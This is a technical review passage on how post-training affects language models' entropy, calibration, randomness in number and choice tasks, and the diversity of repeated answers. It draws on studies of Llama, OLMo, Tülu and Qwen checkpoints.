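Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text without a chat template. An entropy of 0.02 nats corresponds, for example, to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99.7% and 0.3%, and 1.74 nats corresponds to an even choice among nearly six tokens.

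That comparison changes the author, the format and the kind of text at once. To separate their effects, the researchers collected responses to 20 prompts from five post-trained models, including Llama. They then measured Llama's entropy on each set, presenting the responses as an assistant's turn, as a user's turn or without a template. Llama's entropy was lower on text presented as an assistant's turn and on text Llama had written, and it was lowest when both were true.

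When the test was repeated with each of the five models in the assistant role, every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. This suggests that the original result did not arise simply because Llama's responses were easier to predict than the others. The effect was essentially absent in models of about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion.

The checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B show when this gap between a model's own text and other models' text develops:

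- The base model had practically no gap.
- After SFT, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only in the assistant role. In the other two formats it was higher than on other models' text.
- After DPO, it was lower on the model's own text in all three formats.
- RLVR widened the gap, mostly outside the assistant role.

SFT and DPO are off-policy methods, which train on a fixed set of responses rather than on text the model is currently generating. A model can therefore evidently develop this trait without learning from its current outputs. However, this evidence comes from only one model lineage, and each stage also changed the training data.

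Part of the mechanism seems to involve surprise, the negative log-probability that the model had given to the token it then received. Asvin G. and Lindsey appended single tokens of varying likelihood to a text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. With $S$ for surprise and $H$ for the entropy before the token arrived, the results roughly fitted a line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

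Entropy tended to rise after a token more surprising than expected and fall after a less surprising one. The slope $a$ was similar in base and post-trained models. The intercept β was near zero for the base model and for the Instruct model on web text, but strongly negative in chat format, so entropy in chats fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers suggest that confidence may reinforce itself, because the text a confident model generates contains few surprising tokens.

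This may also explain some of the decline in entropy that Yang and colleagues saw over a response in base models. Sampling with top-p 0.9 removes the least likely tokens. When Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled web text from the Llama base model, its entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1 and declined only at lower temperatures.

A model's entropy therefore depends on how it is measured. Measuring a post-trained model on web pages, or on another model's answers, could miss much of the effect. Yang and colleagues used chat templates for the post-trained models only, so the two- to fivefold fall reflects the template as well as the changed weights. To attribute a difference in entropy to training, researchers need to hold constant the text, the role, the position in the response and the decoding settings.

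### Entropy collapse during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, entropy can fall until the model's choices are almost deterministic, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the score $R$ on test problems rose as entropy $H$ fell, following

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

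where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to each model. Since $e^H$ is an effective number of choices, the formula describes a fixed gain in score for each choice lost. At zero entropy the score reaches its ceiling, $b - a$.

The experiments covered eleven open models and used no KL penalty. According to a 2025 summary on Leon Ericsson's blog, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the run, and the models made 76% of their eventual gains in that time. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 steps with an error of about 1%.

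To see why entropy falls, suppose a small update multiplies the probability $p$ of each option by $e^{\eta A}$ and rescales the results, where $A$ is the option's advantage (its reward minus the average) and η is a small step size. The entropy changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p, A).$$

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. The covariance between log-probability and reward is +0.22 if the likelier answer is correct, and entropy falls; it is −0.22 if the other answer is correct, and entropy rises. Cui and colleagues found that this covariance stayed mostly positive during training. Their models lost entropy because training mostly reinforced answers that were already likely.

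*Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a model's maximum possible entropy falls as its average reward rises, once that reward exceeds what choosing uniformly among all possible responses would earn. Even a model that always answers correctly can keep some entropy. If 10 of 100 possible responses are correct, its entropy can be as high as $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats over whole responses. A model whose entropy is well below the maximum can therefore improve without losing any.

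Cui and colleagues' remedy, KL-Cov, is also evidence against a fixed trade-off between entropy and performance. It applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the method, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which it plateaued in ordinary training. The average score of Qwen2.5-32B on seven mathematics benchmarks nevertheless rose from 45.8 to 52.2. The fitted curve therefore describes runs without intervention to preserve entropy and does not limit what other training methods can achieve.

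### Clipping lowers entropy even under random rewards

Some of the entropy collapse comes from clipping. PPO and GRPO reuse each batch of responses for several updates, and they use clipping to keep the model from moving too far from the version that wrote the batch. Clipping depends on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Clip-high stops rewarding further increases in the probability of well-scored tokens once the ratio exceeds an upper bound, often 1.2, and clip-low stops rewarding further decreases for poorly scored tokens once it drops below a lower bound, often 0.8.

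The two limits have opposite effects on entropy, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. A probability above 0.83 cannot grow by 20%, so clip-high mainly holds back rarer tokens, which lowers entropy. Clip-low raises entropy because it mainly keeps rarer tokens from becoming even less likely. This asymmetry matters in language models because one token usually has most of the probability. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solving arithmetic problems, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and 92% after 360 steps.

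To isolate the effect of clipping, the researchers trained models with random rewards, which on average neither raise nor lower entropy. With the usual symmetric limits, clip-high had a stronger effect than clip-low, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. It stayed roughly constant in a model with freshly initialised weights, whose predictions were close to uniform. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything from its reward.

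Real rewards, which reflected correct answers, lowered entropy further. Removing clip-high raised entropy under random rewards, but entropy still fell under real ones. Even so, removing it helped preserve alternatives. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average chance that at least one of 32 attempts solved a mathematics problem rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while the average accuracy of single attempts hardly changed, at 38.0% and 38.2%.

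### Entropy lost before reinforcement learning

A model can also lose much of its entropy during SFT. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then applied the same reinforcement learning to every checkpoint. Longer SFT lowered the entropy at the start of a response from 0.227 to 0.120 nats and raised the single-attempt success rate before reinforcement learning from 15.1% to 18.7%. But the checkpoint with the longest SFT performed worst during reinforcement learning. Its peak chance of solving a problem within ten attempts was 48.1%, compared with 80.6% for the checkpoint with the shortest SFT.

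One proposed explanation is that a group of responses that all earn the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal. If each response succeeds with probability $p$, all eight responses in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^8$. This is 50% at $p = 0.083$ and 85% at $p = 0.02$. The success rate of the most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint had fallen to 0.02 by step 200.

This explains why the checkpoint struggled to recover, but less clearly why its success rate fell, since it began at 18.7%. The effect was also smaller in a second evaluation with 128 samples per problem instead of 20, where the chance of success within ten attempts after reinforcement learning was 59.7% for the shortest SFT and 55.3% for the longest.

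Low entropy did not always predict failure. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, longer SFT lowered entropy from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, but peak results stayed between 86.1% and 89.1%. The model began with success rates of 35% to 41%, so most groups contained both successes and failures.

### Loss of calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. A model that loses entropy can stay calibrated if its accuracy rises to match its confidence. But if post-training sharpens a calibrated model's probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.93 and 0.07, as a strong enough typicality bias would, the model becomes overconfident because its top answer is the same and is correct just as often.

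OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that calibration can worsen while accuracy improves.

More recent work measures confidence in the meaning of an answer, not only in a single token such as A or B. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any format, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before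 answering.

The researchers explain the base models' calibration through their training loss. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce the loss, so pretraining should already have made that correction. The correction is possible only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer, which is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning optimises reward instead of this loss, so it doesn't tend to correct overconfidence in the same way.

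SFT keeps the pretraining loss, but this does not guarantee calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that instruction tuning significantly worsened calibration in several open models. Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced this effect in many settings. Even a model that perfectly matched its SFT examples would be calibrated to those examples, which may be inaccurate.

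Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent measurement in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Post-training multiplied the number of these confident errors by 10 to 35. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.017 to 0.264. Accuracy also fell by about 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair, which accounts for part of the larger gap. Because the measure averages over tokens, predictable filler words can raise a model's apparent confidence in an answer.

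Huang, Li and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, and not to the chat template. Their own counts support this less clearly:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Without the template, about half of the increase in confident errors remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen and 15% for Llama. But the template presumably has this effect because post-training taught the model to respond to it, so post-training may still be the underlying cause. The researchers also changed the DPO objective to limit how far it could widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers. This reduced confident errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO, which is good evidence that the preference objective contributes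 to them.

Overconfidence, like entropy, depends on role. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes evidence that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. Some information about uncertainty survives post-training, however. According to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the confidence that post-trained models state when asked can be better calibrated than their token probabilities.

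## Avoidance of repetition and biased random choices

Requests for random numbers are a useful test of post-training because probability theory gives an exact standard to compare the answers with. Post-trained models deviate from this standard in two ways that seem to conflict. When a user asks for one random number, a model usually gives the same number across separate requests, but when a user asks for ten, it rarely repeats a number within the list. The second bias, repetition aversion, produces fewer repeats within a sequence than chance would.

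Several other effects also involve repetition but have different causes:

- A weak model can fall into a loop and write the same phrase over and over. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, had small base models continue the openings of 16,000 sentences, always picking the most likely token, and the text fell into a loop 82% of the time. Each repetition made the next one more likely, which is the reverse of repetition aversion.
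- A repetition penalty is a decoder setting that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. It can reduce repeats in any model, so researchers need to switch it off before they attribute a lack of repeats to training.
- A model can repeat itself across separate answers, where it has no access to what it wrote before. Post-training increases this kind of repetition. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six commercial systems 200 times each for six different numbers from 1 to 49. Each system's most common set made up between 22.5% and 68% of its valid answers. With fair draws, the chance of seeing any set twice in 200 answers would be about 0.14%. (Żatuchin could not rule out that some companies were returning stored answers.)

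### Ten numbers from 0 to 10

West and Potts tested the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions of it at 8 and 70 billion parameters: Meta's Instruct, and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after its full training recipe.

Each model first generated 1,500 single numbers. By a chi-square measure, the tuned models' numbers were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base model's. Of the tuned models, the Instruct version was the furthest from uniform, answering 7 most of the time, and the SFT version was the closest. The 70B models were less uniform than the 8B ones.

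West and Potts raised the temperature for the 8B tuned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less uniform than the base model's, and the added randomness seemed to go largely into outputs that were not valid answers. This suggests that post-training did more than sharpen the base model's probabilities, since raising the temperature should have undone sharpening alone.

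The researchers then asked for sequences of ten random integers from 0 to 10. If each draw is fair and independent, the probability that all ten differ is

$$\frac{11}{11}\cdot\frac{10}{11}\cdots\frac{2}{11} = \frac{11!}{11^{10}} \approx 0.0015,$$

or about 0.15%. Any particular number is missing from a sequence with probability $(10/11)^{10}$, or about 0.39. An average sequence therefore contains about 6.8 different numbers, and the other 3.2 draws are repeats.

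The most common number of repeats was three for the base model at both sizes, as in truly random sequences, and zero for every tuned model. Over the full range of repeat counts, the base model was closest to chance, followed by the SFT version and then the other tuned models.

### Even frequencies without randomness

When West and Potts pooled all the sequences and counted how often each number appeared, three of the four tuned 70B models were more even than the base model. Their chi-square scores, which are lower for more even counts, were between 18.3 and 22.9, compared with 29.2 for the base model. The fourth tuned model, Instruct, scored 43.6. At 8B, the base model was by far the most even, scoring 13.9 against at least 52.3 for the tuned models.

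Avoiding repeats evens out the totals because a favourite number can appear only once per sequence. Suppose a model always writes ten different numbers out of eleven and leaves one out at random. Each sequence would then contain either zero or one 7, with a variance of 0.083, compared with 0.83 for independent draws. Over many sequences, the model's totals would be more even than a fair random generator's, but its numbers would be easier to predict. After nine numbers only two remain, so an observer could guess the tenth correctly half the time instead of one time in eleven.

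When a model is asked for random numbers separately, its answers are independent but uneven. Numbers within a single sequence can be fairly even, but they depend on one another. Counting how often each number appears detects only the unevenness. Detecting the dependence requires counting repeats or testing how well the earlier numbers predict the next.

In the DPO, full Tülu 3 and Instruct versions, the probability of each number also depended strongly on its position in the sequence, whereas the base and SFT versions showed little of this. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) identified with 92.7% accuracy which of 51 models had written a single list of 294 integers.

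### Games against a predicting opponent

In some games, a predictable player loses. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the model's probabilities and always played the move that beat the model's most likely move. They also tested a version of hide-and-seek in which the model picked one of seven places and the program searched the most likely one.

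| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses (8B / 70B) | Hide-and-seek, rounds in which the program found the model (8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 / −15.0 | 33.1% / 24.5% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 / −21.3 | 59.1% / 46.9% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 / −34.0 | 75.0% / 65.1% |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −40.1 / −33.6 | 77.6% / 66.8% |
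| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −36.9 / −50.1 | 56.5% / 69.0% |

(The rock-paper-scissors scores are in percentage points.)

In hide-and-seek, the program always searches the place where the model is most likely to hide, so the share of rounds it wins is roughly the average probability the model gives to that place. For the 70B models, this probability rose from about 25% in the base model to 47% after SFT and 65% after DPO, and RLVR added less than two points. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT did less damage and DPO did more.

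The tuned models also became more predictable in rock-paper-scissors after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models did not consistently show this pattern.

A real opponent could not read a model's probabilities, so a tuned model would do better against a person than these scores suggest. West and Potts also note that the wording of the base model's instructions may have differed slightly, which makes the size of its advantage uncertain. This problem does not affect the comparison between the SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 3, which share a prompt format.

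### Sampling from a requested distribution

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies the same weakness because social scientists sometimes use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. That method assumes each answer is a random draw from the range of answers real people would give.

When asked 200 times for a uniform random integer, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls on the range 1 to 100 and 7 in 97% of calls on the range 1 to 10. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

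The strength of this habit varies widely among newer models. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, but GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls. The habit also extends beyond numbers. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models to choose at random between equivalent options, such as synonyms, directions or positions in an image. In the most extreme cases, a model chose one option 97% of the time when an even split would give it 25%. They did not test base models, so their results cannot show how much of this comes from post-training.

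Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for uneven distributions. When the prompt requested A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. The model evidently identified the more likely answer from the instruction and gave only that one.

The instruction made the model's choice less random, widening the gap between the log-probabilities of A and B from 6.5 to 14.75 nats. The wider gap corresponds to odds of about 2.5 million to one, when the prompt had asked for 7 to 3. Restoring the requested odds would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

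### The effect of each training stage

Jang and colleagues tested open models to find out where this behaviour arises. They drew 200 answers for each of five target distributions and measured the total variation distance from the target, which is the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. A model that always gave the likeliest answer would average 0.54 on these five targets. Random draws from the targets would average about 0.04, because 200 draws rarely match a target exactly.

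The average for OLMo 2 7B rose at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO contributed about equally, and RLVR added much less, as it did in the hide-and-seek results for Tülu 3, which was trained with a similar recipe.

The base model saw three worked examples in its prompt, while the tuned models received only the instruction in their chat template. The first increase could therefore have come partly from the change of prompt. To remove this possibility, the researchers kept the base model's prompt and changed only the weights. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ are the weights before and after tuning, they built models with the weights

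$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 pushes the weights a quarter further in the same direction. These were the average distances from the targets:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
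| Qwen2.5, base to Instruct | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

For OLMo 2, the result at α = 1 was almost the same as with the chat template, so the increase after SFT came from the weights. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.459 with the fixed prompt and 0.540 with the chat template, so the template accounts for some of the effect. A model that always gave the most likely answer would also have a distance of 0.540.

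Another control tested whether any long further training would have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model and continues pretraining on trillions of non-instruction tokens. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that instruction tuning causes the problem, but they do not show which part of the instruction data or training objective is responsible.

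### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

The models that failed to sample from these distributions could still describe them. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o. The model failed on all eight that requested one answer at a time, with average distances between 0.43 and 0.52, even when the prompt mentioned the bias or included 20 correctly distributed examples. Asking for a list of 20 answers, or for the probabilities themselves, reduced the distance to 0.03.

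One failed prompt had GPT-4o generate a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, a number below 0.7 should give A. GPT-4o generated only numbers between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time. Step-by-step reasoning could not help because the procedure still needed a random number from the model.

GPT-4o composed its lists to fit the target, which makes their success less impressive. For the uniform target on 1 to 5, ten lists of 20 matched it exactly, whereas 200 random draws would typically be at a distance of about 0.06 from it. The answers also came in nearly the same order in every list, and lists of coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list of one item, the distance rose back to between 0.30 and 0.60.

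In these tests the prompt stated the target distribution, so the model could describe it by copying. A harder test used 100 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys and did not give the model the results. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, the distribution of its pooled answers was at an average distance of 0.46 from the real one. When it estimated the distribution directly, the average distance was 0.22. So the model had some information about how opinions vary that its individual answers did not reflect.

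This ability does not depend on post-training, since the Llama 3.1 8B base model could also write lists of 20 that roughly matched the five targets, with distances from 0.01 to 0.17. Post-training left the ability intact or improved it, but made single answers worse. This is consistent with verbalized sampling's success in recovering varied jokes and poems.

### Human ideas of randomness

People make similar mistakes. About a tenth of the digits in a random sequence should repeat the digit before, but people trying to produce such a sequence strongly avoid repeats, according to *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation*. They also favour 7. In studies that Ansari reviews, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose it when asked for a number from 0 to 9.

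In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) found that language models simulating coin flips switch between heads and tails too often and avoid long runs, in many cases more strongly than people do. They found evidence that neither memorised sequences nor the way models split text into tokens fully explains the excess switching.

Models may have learned to avoid repetition from text in which people made up "random" sequences. But pretraining on such text is not enough, because the Llama 3.1 base model produced about as many repeats as expected by chance. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, suggest that fine-tuning may help a model apply patterns it could not previously use. However, post-training does not always produce this bias. In their experiments, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 alternated more often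 than chance and GPT-4 did so less strongly, but ChatGPT showed no clear bias.

Even a weak preference in human ratings could also teach a model to avoid repeats. Raising the share of sequences without repeats from 0.15% to 50% means multiplying their odds by about 650. At β = 0.1, this takes a reward gap of 0.65, which corresponds to raters choosing the sequence without repeats 66% of the time. Researchers could look for such a preference in the data Ai2 has published for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. However, ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because Tülu 3 already avoided repeats after SFT, before its preference training.

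### Biases already in the base model

The Llama 3.1 base model's preference for 7 is common. Ansari found that 7 was the most likely answer on the range 1 to 10 in 11 of 16 tests of base models and 28 of 33 tests of tuned models.

On wider ranges, the base model's preferences poorly predict the tuned model's. When the range was 1 to 30, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, with a probability of 0.18. The tuned version gave 17 a probability of 0.0004 and 15 a probability of 0.993. Raising the base probabilities to a power could not produce this change, because it keeps the answers in the same order of likelihood.

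Post-training also introduced a bias against round numbers. On the range 1 to 30, base models gave 10 and 20 slightly more than a fair share of the probability, while tuned models gave them only 6% of a fair share. Ansari points out that avoiding round numbers is not part of the account of human choices he tested. But the studies behind that account used ranges such as 0 to 9 and 20 to 29, which contain no multiples of ten except at the ends, so they provide little evidence about whether people also avoid round numbers.

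Samanta and colleagues give the base model a larger role. In 15 random-choice tasks, they found that the distribution of an SFT model's answers usually matched one that the base model already produced with at least one of 100 lead-ins. DPO and the final stage then mostly concentrated probability on the same answers. This is compatible with Ansari's finding, because he used only one base-model prompt. But a search through 100 distributions for the closest match is likely to find something similar. The researchers could even match Tülu 3's answers to a distribution from OLMo 2's base model, which could mean that different base models share the same preferences or just that the search finds matches too easily.

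### Training towards one best answer

Another explanation is that post-training teaches a model to commit to a single answer, because variety earns no reward. This could explain why predictability continued to rise during DPO.

RLHF is not necessary for this effect. Mistral's 7B Instruct model, whose public description mentions SFT but no RLHF, had an average distance of 0.45 from Jang and colleagues' targets, compared with 0.20 for its base model. SFT could cause the effect if other post-trained models wrote the examples. A model may also learn to concentrate probability on one answer, even when many would do, if each prompt in the data comes with only one.

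Jang and colleagues propose scoring a model's answers in groups, giving a higher score when the answers have the right distribution. They have not yet trained a model this way.

Pressure towards one best answer explains models' favourite numbers better than it explains why they avoid repetition. It could lead a model to write nearly the same list every time, but that list could just as well contain three repeats. For the list to contain none, something in the examples or ratings must also have favoured lists that look random to people.

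## Sameness across repeated answers

When a model is asked repeatedly for a random number, sameness is easy to count because two answers either match or they don't. Two metaphors or short stories almost never match word for word, so researchers have to measure how similar they are. The result depends on whether they compare wording, meaning or structure.

Token entropy and the branching factor don't measure how much a model's ideas vary across repeated answers. Suppose a model writes 100-token metaphors about time, and its first token selects one of eight equally likely ideas and determines every later token. Its average entropy is only 0.02 nats per token, even though its answers contain eight different ideas. Suppose another model always compares time to a river in a 20-token sentence, choosing evenly between two synonyms at ten places while the other tokens are fixed. Its average entropy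 is 0.35 nats per token, and it can write 1,024 different sentences, but they all express the same idea.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) measured token-level diversity and diversity between whole outputs separately, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently.

### Measures of diversity

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. If a set of answers contains $T$ n-grams, of which $U$ are different, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the version that Karouzos and colleagues use is

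$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)},$$

averaged over $n$ from 1 to 5. The denominator corrects for the length of the answers.

To compare meanings, researchers convert each answer into an embedding and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair. The similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity.

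The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. For $K$ answers, researchers put the similarities in a $K \times K$ table, divide it by $K$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

It is 1 if all the answers are identical and $K$ if they are all unrelated.

These measures can disagree. Take two invented sets of four metaphors:

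- Set A: "Time is a river", "Hours flow like water", "Days drift slowly downstream", "Our moments stream past".
- Set B: "Time is a river", "Time is a thief", "Time is a candle", "Time is a tailor".

Suppose an embedding model gives every pair in set A a similarity of 0.9 and every pair in set B a similarity of 0.5.

| | Different words, out of 16 | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
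| Set A, one idea | 16 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Set B, four ideas | 7 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

Counting words makes set A look more varied, while the other two measures favour set B. (The Vendi score of set B is below 4 because its metaphors share a topic and a form.)

Two sets of answers can also have the same average embedding distance but different Vendi scores. If 16 answers form two unrelated groups of eight identical answers, the average distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If every pair of the 16 answers is 0.53 apart, the average distance is the same but the Vendi score is 7.7.

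### Three lineages from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on where diversity falls. They compared 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times, and most tasks had about 500 prompts.

The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity. The figures are averages over the 15 tasks, and the RL-Zero row also averages over six models.

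| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same sequence of methods but lost diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Think's SFT examples came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, whereas Instruct's came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Two teacher models probably give a narrower range of answers for Think to learn from during SFT. DPO then had less variety left to remove from Think.

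The comparison cannot establish this, however, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint. The −38 in the table is relative to the base model. Compared with the checkpoint it started from, Instruct's SFT raised diversity, from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. This is good evidence that SFT on a different dataset can restore some lost variety, but nobody knows how much diversity the base model would have lost if trained directly on the Instruct data. The two datasets also differ in more than their number of teachers, since Instruct's examples include function calls and leave out the reasoning. A cleaner test would be to collect answers to the same prompts from two teachers and from ten, then train the same base model separately on each set.

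The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

RL-Zero's 93% may partly reflect how little this training changed the models. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. But one RL-Zero model improved from below 20% to about 66% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and its answers there were slightly more varied than the base model's. So reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without reducing the overall variety of its answers.

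The base model's answers varied somewhat more at its recommended settings than at the shared temperature of 0.6, so these figures probably slightly understate the loss of variety.

### More varied wording, fewer meanings

In story writing, the final Think model used a wider range of phrases than the base model, but its stories were more alike. The n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

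Base models easily fall into loops at low temperatures, and a story that repeats itself contains few different n-grams. This may explain some of the rise in the n-gram score. The score did not rise on every task. Think's score fell from 0.67 to 0.59 on one-sentence news summaries and from 0.45 to 0.32 on GSM8K.

Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. On questions about contested values, Think's answers had 78% less embedding diversity than the base model's, but they contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different points of view or just inconsistency.

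### Removing the reasoning

A reasoning model might give similar answers because it always reasons in the same format. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each of Think's replies with an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered immediately. They concluded that this did not restore diversity, and that the loss of diversity was therefore in the weights.

Their measurements support this for most tasks. On GSM8K the embedding distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, and on HumanEval it fell from 0.117 to 0.060. But summaries became much more varied:

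| Source of the texts summarised | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Removing Think's reasoning recovered most of the lost diversity in its summaries of Reddit posts, but the summaries also got worse. An AI judge preferred them to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38% with reasoning. The added diversity may therefore come largely from bad summaries. Even so, the format of the reply clearly affects diversity on some tasks.

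### Removing wrong answers or narrowing right ones

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all answers and then among only the correct ones, to separate this effect from real narrowing. For example, if diversity falls by 0.10 overall and by 0.06 among correct answers, about 60% of the loss is narrowing and the rest comes from removing errors.

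These are the results for the base model and the final Instruct model, with the share calculated from their embedding distances:

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share due to narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
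| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The researchers' own estimates are broadly similar except for MBPP, where they attribute only 38% of the loss to narrowing. The method also only works on prompts with at least two correct answers. The base model has fewer such problems, and they are probably easier, so the two models' correct answers come from somewhat different sets of problems.

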